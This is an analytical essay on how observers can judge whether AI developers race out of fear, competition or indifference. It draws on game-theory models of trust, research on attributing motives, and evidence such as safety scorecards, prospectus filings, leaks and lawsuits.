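A small game with invented payoffs shows how much a developer's judgment of its rival's intentions matters. Two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and the racer gets 2.

A developer with these payoffs wants to restrain itself as long as its rival does, since mutual restraint is worth 3 to it and racing alone is worth only 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a stag hunt has two equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would race no matter how much it trusted its rival.

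Let q be a developer's trust in its rival, and assume for now that a rival willing to restrain itself does so. Restraint then yields 3q on average, and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good as racing when q is 0.5 or more.

Suppose the observer's trust starts at 0.6, so it restrains itself, and then it sees the rival race. Of 100 possible rivals, 60 would be well-meaning (they would restrain themselves if others did) and 40 would not. All 40 race, and so do half of the 60, because they fear the observer will. Only 30 of the 70 racers are well-meaning, so trust falls to 30/70, or about 0.43. Because this is below 0.5, the observer starts to race.

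If the rival was one of the 30 frightened developers, both developers wanted joint restraint, and each now gets 1 instead of 3. The race also sustains itself, because once each no longer expects restraint from the other, well-meaning developers race just as the others do, and further racing reveals nothing about their intentions. Trust therefore stays at 0.43, and both keep racing.

The result depends on the share of well-meaning developers who race from fear. An observer who ignores fear, as Butterfield thought people tend to, assumes this share is zero. It treats racing as proof of bad aims, and its trust drops to 0. In the example it would have raced even with trust at 0.43, so the error does not change its immediate choice. But under Bayes's rule a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence follows, so the rival could not regain its trust by pausing later. An observer who assumes every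 well-meaning developer races from fear makes the opposite error. It learns nothing from the racing, keeps its trust at 0.6 and continues to restrain itself, even if the rival is one of the 40 who will exploit that restraint.

When trust starts at 0.6, restraint remains the better choice only if at least two thirds of well-meaning developers would race from fear. That share depends partly on the observer's own conduct. A company that has just announced a huge new data centre or dropped a safety promise has given decent rivals good reason to be afraid. If they then speed up, the company should draw weaker conclusions about their character than a bystander would about an unprovoked rival.

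Even if the observer trusts the rival, a frightened rival will keep racing until its own trust in the observer reaches 0.5. One way the observer can raise that trust is to make a sacrifice that shows its good intentions.

Some of the 40 who always race may be indifferent to harm, but others may believe the risk is small and see no point in restraint. Developers acting from competitive pressure or perceived threat belong among the 60, provided they would slow down if the rivals they worry about did. So when trust falls from 0.6 to 0.43, the observer thinks the rival is less likely to reciprocate, but still can't tell whether the rival is indifferent to harm or believes the risk is small.

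### Three zones of trust

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin*, published that July, with this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather stop might fail to do so.

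In the model, two firms advance a technology until they stop, and stopping is permanent. While either is still advancing, both face a constant risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. The risk is high enough that each firm would rather stop if the other did. But it is hard for both to stop because news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a random delay, and because each firm suspects that the other may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. Trust in this model is the probability that the rival is rational.

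In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the model, the discount rate is 0.1, the disaster rate is 1 per unit of time, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. If the unit of time is a year and news takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas give the values below, in years of profit at the current rate.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Stop at a date when a rational rival also stops | Keep going until there is proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race for ever, as the rival does |
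|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 2.59 | 2.03 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

At 5% trust, two rational firms would do slightly better by both stopping on the same date than by racing forever. But each would do better still by waiting for proof that the other had stopped, because the harm from stopping when the rival is crazy outweighs the benefit of a small chance of a safe outcome. Stopping first is even worse for a firm than stopping on the same date. Since both wait, neither stops. Low trust (below about 8.7%) therefore ends in disaster in every equilibrium, because whatever date the firms expect to stop on, each would rather wait and see.

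Between 8.7% and about 17.4%, it is an equilibrium for both firms to stop on the same date, and also for both to race forever. A firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. Above 17.4%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race until it learned that the firm had stopped, and this limits how long rational firms can keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop, which is about 4% if there is an even chance that the rival is rational.

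These thresholds are far below the trust game's 0.5 because a joint stop is worth ten years of profit, while a firm that stops when its rival is crazy loses less than half a year's. The percentages depend on these payoffs, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for real companies.

Modest improvements in monitoring can lead firms to race when they could otherwise have stopped. If a firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational and news takes longer than roughly 28 months on average, both firms stopping on the same date can be an equilibrium, because a firm that waited for proof would run a long risk of disaster in the meantime. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so the joint stop fails and the firms race in every equilibrium. Monitoring helps again only when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to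 follow soon enough. Governments that sponsor inspections of AI companies might therefore get worse results from modest improvements than from none if trust is low. Even instant news cannot prevent a race between firms that put the chance of a rational rival below about 4.7%.

These results depend on stopping being permanent, but a pause in AI development can be reversed. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support earlier stops or sustain longer races. Still, a rational firm with low trust behaves identically to a crazy one in the model, so a developer that won't slow down without proof that its rival has done so may be entirely sincere.

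### How leaders and intelligence services read adversaries

These models assume that observers weigh the right evidence correctly. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what real observers did in three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's at the end of the Cold War. Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to trace which indicators leaders and their intelligence services cited when they judged an adversary's long-term intentions.

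Yarhi-Milo compared two established theories with her own. In the capabilities thesis, observers infer an adversary's aims from its armaments, and in the behaviour thesis, they infer them from costly signals. Her "selective attention" thesis is that leaders and intelligence organisations notice different things. Leaders rely on their own theories and expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from meeting the other side, and they sometimes ignore costly signals. Intelligence organisations rely on the adversary's military inventory, which they have years of practice in counting. The historical record strongly supported her thesis and gave the other two mixed support.

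Personal impressions can mislead in either direction. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims were changing, and he was largely right. Three cases, two of them involving the same pair of countries, cannot establish how often leaders are misled. But they make it doubtful that sending a costly signal is enough for rivals to read it as game theorists expect.

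Personal history is at least as prominent among AI developers. Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees after clashing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over safety and other issues (Hindustan Times, *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*). Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces a race-like dynamic to the split between the two companies. If Yarhi-Milo's findings carry over, each chief executive's view of the other may depend more on past disputes than on this year's safety reports. Outside analysts who follow benchmark scores and computing power are closer to the intelligence services. They measure a developer's capabilities and may mistake them for its intentions.

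### How far the analogy holds for AI developers

Alex Ray applied Jervis's four cases to AI developers in a short forum comment, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray replaces offence with capabilities, meaning the ability to take strategically powerful actions with AI, and defence with safety, meaning that the systems in use do not threaten catastrophe. Ray thinks developers are in the doubly dangerous case, because investing in capabilities brings an advantage and outsiders can't credibly determine how an organisation divides its effort between the two. However, Ray describes the analogy as weak.

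The analogy between states and AI developers is weakest on defence. A fortress protects the state that builds it from its neighbours, but Larkfield's safety work protects others from Larkfield's own mistakes, not Larkfield from a careless rival's. A developer that wants only to be safe therefore has no equivalent of a fortress, though it can try to influence the rival or get ahead of it. This makes the dilemma worse for AI developers than Jervis's table suggests, at least where they fear catastrophe more than lost sales.

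The analogy works better for the problem outsiders face in telling postures apart. Researchers often use similar methods to make a model safer and to make it more useful, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier both to control and to sell. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find the same problem between states. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they argue that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions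 is the main source of danger before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the faster race being more transparent, and competitors have little reason to be more open.

Critics of Jervis objected that most weapons serve both attack and defence. Glaser answered that the useful comparison is between both sides having a weapon and neither having it. The same comparison gives a rough way to sort AI developers' ambiguous practices. Two developers are clearly less dangerous if both test for eight weeks than if neither does. It is much less clear whether they are less dangerous when both build AI agents that speed up safety research along with all other research, so calling such agents safety work does not show that a developer is pursuing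 safety.

Some safety postures are easy to fake. Ray points out that a developer can win recruits, partners and public support by merely seeming to put safety first. It could warn the public about AI, publish principles and even staff a safety team well, yet abandon all of these once they made it fall behind rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Albergotti relied on his long experience of weighing corporate claims, and Sacks had a policy to defend, so the exchange is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. The two views are also partly compatible, because a company can sincerely fear a technology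 and profit from saying so.

States in Jervis's theory have no ruler above them, whereas the leading American developers share a government that could bind them all at once. It has so far used that power sparingly. In September 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent Amodei a letter calling his answers about cybersecurity incidents "insufficient" and complaining that Anthropic had not released the logs Casar had requested. A single member of Congress can only request such logs, but a statute or a subpoena could compel Anthropic to release them. Jervis's account fits the relationship between American and Chinese developers better, because they have no common authority above them.

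Unlike generals, employees of AI developers also move between rivals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had done research there and at OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he said that the companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Staff can also find out directly what their counterparts think. Fortune (2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Earlier that year, when the Department of War was pressing AI companies, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter of solidarity with Anthropic. They wrote that officials were playing on each company's fear that another would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none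 of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). The signatories were in a trust game themselves. They could raise one another's trust, but they didn't control what their employers would do. Movement between companies can also spread distrust, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and took their doubts about it with them.

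Companies also differ from states in having customers. Hindustan Times reports that startup founders and software executives began moving to cheaper models after Anthropic released products that competed with other companies' tools. A lost customer may come back next year, which is another reason falling behind should frighten a company less than a state. But customers can leave quickly, so competitive pressure may be stronger and more constant than anything a peacetime government feels. An observer who uses the security dilemma to explain a developer's haste may therefore mistake fear of losing sales for fear of a rival.

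### Distrust as a justification

A developer that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals may gain an incentive to keep distrusting them. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before writing, argues that much of the company's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead. The more charitably it comes to view its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an institutional incentive to stay pessimistic, especially about Altman and OpenAI. He does not accuse the company of indifference, since he believes it selects for altruistic people and is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks the same incentive works on individuals, because people who think of themselves as altruists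 find it painful to consider that their work may have done harm. He says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

If he is right, perceived threat is harder to establish as an explanation than it looks. In Larkfield's equation, the leaders' fear of the rival caused the loss of precautions. Zarkesh describes the reverse effect as well, in which a company that is already moving fast comes to need a dangerous rival. Its leaders could sincerely fear that rival, so proving their sincerity would not show that fear made them hurry.

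This is one former employee's view, and his evidence doesn't separate the effect of the incentive from other causes. He says Anthropic gradually went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all to treating progress towards self-improving AI as desirable, and that it removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Ordinary competitive pressure could explain both changes, and he himself says safety policies gave way "in the name of competitive pressures". A belief can also be true even when someone has an incentive to hold it. In a later passage of the letter, which IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* relays in Chinese, he accepts that distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons, and recalls being frightened because the company seemed careless about some risks. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Like employees who stay, he has a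 reason to conclude that he made the right choice.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Amodei has long defended his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", by arguing that safety advances by leading developers eventually spread to the rest. That would justify staying at the front even if rivals meant well, so it partly answers Zarkesh's point. Zarkesh replies that the strategy hasn't worked, because Anthropic has alienated the people it hoped to influence. Amodei has also said that his main concern is authoritarian governments catching up with the United States in AI, which he could still fear even if he came to trust OpenAI completely.

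On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In the 1 December revision of his letter, Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for this, but he is more impressed by OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He calls that decision "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same.

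A suspicious reader could interpret the same disclosure differently. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report, outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code base, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies. Zarkesh himself acknowledges that OpenAI may expect limits defined by perplexity to favour it. He criticises Amodei for giving the disclosure a single sentence in his essay. A company with a stake in distrusting OpenAI might respond that briefly, but so might a fair-minded company that knew outsiders couldn't check the figures.

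## Assembling the record of a developer's conduct

Arguments about a developer's motives often start from one striking act, such as a shortened test period or an abandoned promise, which people who already distrust the company find easy to explain. A dated log of the company's decisions guards against this if the observer also records those that don't fit the explanation well.

### The evidence log

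Each entry records one decision that changed the risk and the date the company made it. The observer also notes what else the company could have done, what it knew at the time, what it would have given up by taking the safer course, and what its rivals were doing that month. Three invented entries for Larkfield show the format. One mentions a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model and what it found.

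| Date | Decision | Alternatives | What Larkfield knew | Cost of the safer course | Rivals that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Cut testing from eight weeks to two | Four weeks, or a limited release | Testers found a serious fault in week six last time | Up to six weeks of sales | One competitor had announced a launch date |
| 17 March | Released the model without a system card | Publish one, as for its last three models | Unknown | A few days of staff time | Both main competitors published theirs |
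| 2 April | Kept a filter that blocks some biology questions | Loosen the filter | Paying customers had complained | Two lost contracts | One competitor had loosened its own |

Observers will overlook omissions such as the missing system card unless they compare Larkfield's conduct with its past practice, its promises or its rivals' conduct in the same month. Publishing the card would also have taken few resources, so Larkfield could not easily blame competition for its absence. The biology filter is a precaution, so a critic compiling a case against Larkfield would probably leave it out.

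Real companies have mixed records too. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, but also weakened its pledge to pause development. Someone collecting evidence that Anthropic's character is good, or that it is bad, would be tempted to record only one of these actions.

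An act is weak evidence of motive if the company had no choice. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. An observer who knew only that the model was no longer available could have mistaken this for a voluntary precaution by Anthropic.

The column for what the company knew is usually the hardest to fill, and hindsight easily distorts it. A fault that surfaces in May belongs in Larkfield's March entry only if its testers had already warned of it. Sometimes the right entry is that the leaders did not know. The Future of Life Institute describes how Amodei was pressed on Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained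 that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. An observer would then want to record whether Anthropic could have found out how the system was used.

### Policies, system cards and incident reports

Sources differ in what they can show and in how reliable they are. A published safety policy is excellent evidence of what a company promised and when, and its revision history shows when the promise changed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. But a policy doesn't show whether staff followed it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often retire documents or place them several layers deep in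 their websites, so observers should also save dated copies.

A system card is closer to a record of conduct, since it describes tests the company says it ran. But the company still decides what to include, and a card can list every test yet omit how long the testers had. Outsiders can rarely check the results. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

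Incident reports establish when events happened and often contain details that a company would rather not publish. But the company with the most to lose usually writes them, which is why Representative Casar wanted Anthropic's logs as well as its answers. Counting incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and two equally careless companies may have very different numbers of incidents by chance.

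These documents seldom show who made a decision. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, searched the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI. They also counted words such as "safety", "fair" and "transparent" in three companies' technical reports, which made up 391 of nearly 98,000 words. The count is weak evidence of anything beyond word choice, and Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that companies don't write technical reports to explain their sense of responsibility.

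### What the scorecards measure

Outside scorecards condense many documents into one number, and readers can easily mistake a low number for proof of bad faith. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked only for evidence published by the company itself by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 363 (about 76%), and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

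The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did best on identifying AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. Half of them made no models that produce either and mostly earned their points without doing anything, but the eight that made such models still averaged 83.9%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure can be right. No company met all three of the commitment's indicators, so with eleven zeros the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

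A zero in this study means that the search found no adequate published evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company with good security has an obvious reason not to describe it. A company with a secret programme to catch insiders gets the same zero as a company with no programme. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Even where a zero reflects a missing safeguard, it doesn't show whether the leaders were indifferent, couldn't spare the engineers or thought theft unlikely.

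High scores warrant the same caution. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also excluded leaks and journalism, partly for fairness, which let the companies control their own scores.

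The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

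OpenAI's 83.3% on one scorecard doesn't contradict its C on the other. Wang's team checked whether a company had documented a minimum step by the end of 2024, while the index's experts judged how good its practices were about 18 months later, against a much more demanding standard.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, xAI answered the institute's previous survey but not this one, and its grade fell from D to F. The experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from not answering the survey. The institute is not neutral either. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that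 it would be safe. A company that thinks the ban is mistaken can therefore lose marks for its opinion, whatever precautions it takes.

### What a prospectus adds

Companies have to be more careful in securities filings than in blog posts, because investors can sue them over false statements. Anthropic filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 for its first sale of shares to the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages concern risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

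The threat of lawsuits also makes the list of risks in a prospectus longer. A company can get into trouble for omitting a risk but seldom for including one, so a warning is weak evidence of how likely the company's leaders think the event is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

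Summaries can make such a warning sound like an admission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The longer quotation in Boston 25 News is about advanced AI systems in general, if developers build and run them without enough safeguards and oversight, which is a much weaker admission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The same document can both overstate and understate risks, because lawyers add them and people selling shares soften them.

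The prospectus is more useful for estimating what Anthropic could lose by taking precautions. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* includes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, and since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs.

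A long delay could be expensive for Anthropic, but these figures don't show that a six-month delay would cut its sales by 80%, because customers might keep buying the older model. Yeni Şafak points out that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, which suggests that a company can regain the lead. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. So in the short run, a delay would probably threaten Anthropic's market rank more than its survival.

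The dates of the filing also matter. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing, so for almost five months its executives were speaking in public while preparing to sell shares. Amodei's call to pace the frontier, made in September, may have been entirely sincere, but anyone logging it should note that investors were part of the audience. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, so an observer comparing the two companies will find far more admissions from Anthropic simply because it filed first.

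### Leaks, departures and the courtroom

Leaks and former employees supply what official documents leave out, such as how much time testers actually had and who objected. The 2025 reports about OpenAI's shortened testing came from people involved. But leakers choose what to pass on, and people who resign over safety have a reason to describe the company they left as unsafe. An observer should record when each former employee left and what each source saw firsthand, and should count people who heard the same rumour as one source.

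A lawsuit can force the release of documents that nobody meant to publish. Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose for gain. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in April and May 2026.

The litigation made public some emails written long before the dispute. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and added that OpenAI should not give Musk the means to become a dictator himself. Private messages like these are better evidence of perceived threat than a press release, but people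 also write emails to persuade, and Altman was trying to interest Musk in a project.

Brockman's diary, by contrast, was private. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Musk's side used the diary as evidence of greed. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted it out of context, and it published longer passages to support this. A person can think about getting rich and worry about a dictatorship in the same year, so neither document rules out the motive suggested by the other.

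When witnesses testify under oath, lawyers can also ask how they know what they claim. Sutskever had written a memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of dishonesty, which on its own would have looked like first-hand knowledge. When lawyers questioned him in 2025, he said that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had accepted some of it without checking with the other people concerned.

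None of this gives a fair sample of what went on inside OpenAI. Lawyers request documents that bear on their claims, each side picks the passages that help it, and confidential legal advice stays private. Because the dispute was about money and non-profit status, evidence about safety testing could emerge only incidentally. Much of the record is nearly ten years old, and no comparable lawsuit has made internal files from Anthropic or Google DeepMind public. The court also did not rule on anyone's motives, because Musk's claims failed for being filed too late.

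### When developers explain themselves

A developer has strong reasons to describe its own motives favorably. In the prospectus, Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization". That may be true, but they were writing for prospective investors.

Hassabis and Amodei were addressing a different audience, which included political and business leaders, when they said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. They gave up nothing by saying this, because the condition was unmet and nobody could hold either man to his word. Such offers have become common. The Future of Life Institute observes that they depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and that no company has committed to going first. The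 offers also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Executives could make such an offer whether they strongly want a pause or are confident that the condition will never be met.

Such statements still belong in the log, with the date, audience and exact condition, so that later conduct can be compared with them. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. On that reading, Anthropic attached much the same condition when writing for investors, with legal liability for what it wrote. This makes it more likely that the condition is settled policy, but not more likely that the company hopes it will be met. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals was new and needs its own entry.

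### What stays out of sight

Even a careful log has large gaps. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may never learn when that use began or what tests preceded it. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company.

Precautions can go unseen too. If Larkfield's engineers abandon a dangerous experiment before anyone outside the company hears of it, the company gets no credit. Failures that harm nobody may also stay hidden, so it is hard to say whether the public record makes developers look better or worse than they are.

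Confidentiality terms keep some witnesses quiet. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids those who sign it to speak ill of the company. Silence from Meta's former staff is therefore poor evidence that they saw nothing wrong. Redactions similarly limit what outside reviews can reveal, as they did when METR examined Anthropic.

Some of the best-informed critics are also competitors. Musk runs a rival AI developer, xAI, and stood to gain if the court restrained OpenAI. That interest affects which documents he looked for, though it doesn't make them false. Commercial ties can also discourage criticism. Google competes with Anthropic while owning shares in it, supplying its computing power and reselling its models, so Google's silence about a lapse at Anthropic would be hard to interpret.

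## Tests that separate the explanations

According to its log, Larkfield cut its testing in March, just after a competitor announced a launch date. To judge whether the competitor explains the cut, an observer also needs to know what other developers did that month, what Larkfield does when no rival is about to launch, and whether it cuts testing each time one is. The social psychologist Harold Kelley based a theory of how people explain behaviour on these three comparisons, which he called consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. His main prediction, made in 1967 and quoted in McArthur (1972), is that people look for a cause outside the actor when all three are high.

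Competition is the likely cause if Larkfield's rivals also cut their testing in March and Larkfield cuts its own whenever, and only when, a rival is about to launch. If only Larkfield cuts testing, and does so even when no rival is about to launch, the cause is more likely to be internal.

Kelley also formulated the discounting principle, which holds that observers should not attribute an action to one cause when another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, give the example of a balloon that rises on a windy day. Observers should not conclude that it contains helium, because the wind may have lifted it. Similarly, if the pressure on Larkfield would have made almost any company cut its tests, observers can learn little about Larkfield's character from the cut.

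The division between character and situation is too coarse to separate these explanations. Perceived threat involves both, since the rival is outside the company and the fear of it is inside. Competitive pressure does too, because it works only on a company that wants to win or survive. Kelley's comparisons are still a good place to start, but they need refining before they can separate five explanations.

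### How observers misjudge motives

People often infer character from actions that somebody else dictated. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 Duke University students read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a student at another university. The exam question had either let the writer choose a side or told him which side to take. The Duke students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). When the writer had chosen his side, the average estimate was 59.6 for a pro-Castro answer and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one. When the question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. That gap is about half as large, but there would have been no gap if the students had disregarded the dictated answers.

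The students also disagreed far more about the writer who had defended Castro because he was told to than about any other writer. Some judged him by what he wrote, and others by the fact that he had no choice. Observers of AI companies probably disagree in a similar way when a company known for caution does something risky under obvious pressure.

Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias, and many experiments have reproduced it. But Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that it need not be a mistake, because instructions rarely compel everyone. In one study they cite, fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write an essay in favour of a controversial school policy. Someone who writes the essay is therefore somewhat more likely than average to agree with it. In their model, a rational observer would ignore the essay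 almost completely only if more than about 98% of people would have complied.

As in the trust game, Larkfield's decision to cut its tests is weaker evidence of indifference if most well-meaning companies would have done the same under the same pressure. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that Larkfield is indifferent, and is sure that an indifferent company would cut its tests. If 98% of companies that care about the harm would also have cut theirs, the probability of indifference barely rises, to 30.4%. If only 60% would have, it rises to 42%.

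People can also make the opposite error and overestimate outside influence. Walker and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone in which people who already knew a writer's opinions did this. Similarly, someone convinced that Larkfield's leaders are decent may blame competition for everything Larkfield does.

People are still less even-handed when they belong to one of the rival sides. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engaged in political conflict. People said their own party was motivated more by love of its own side (average rating 4.47) than by hatred of the other (3.63). They said the opposite about the other party, rating hatred at 4.56 and love at 3.53. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern when explaining violence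 by their own side and by the other, though Palestinians rated their own side's love and hatred almost equally. In another sample, Israelis who put more weight on Palestinian hatred were somewhat less willing to negotiate.

Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, and they don't claim that either side was wrong about the other. They also did not study companies, where the relevant contrast is between protecting the public and pursuing rank. Still, Butterfield described much the same asymmetry between states, and rival developers are probably prone to it too.

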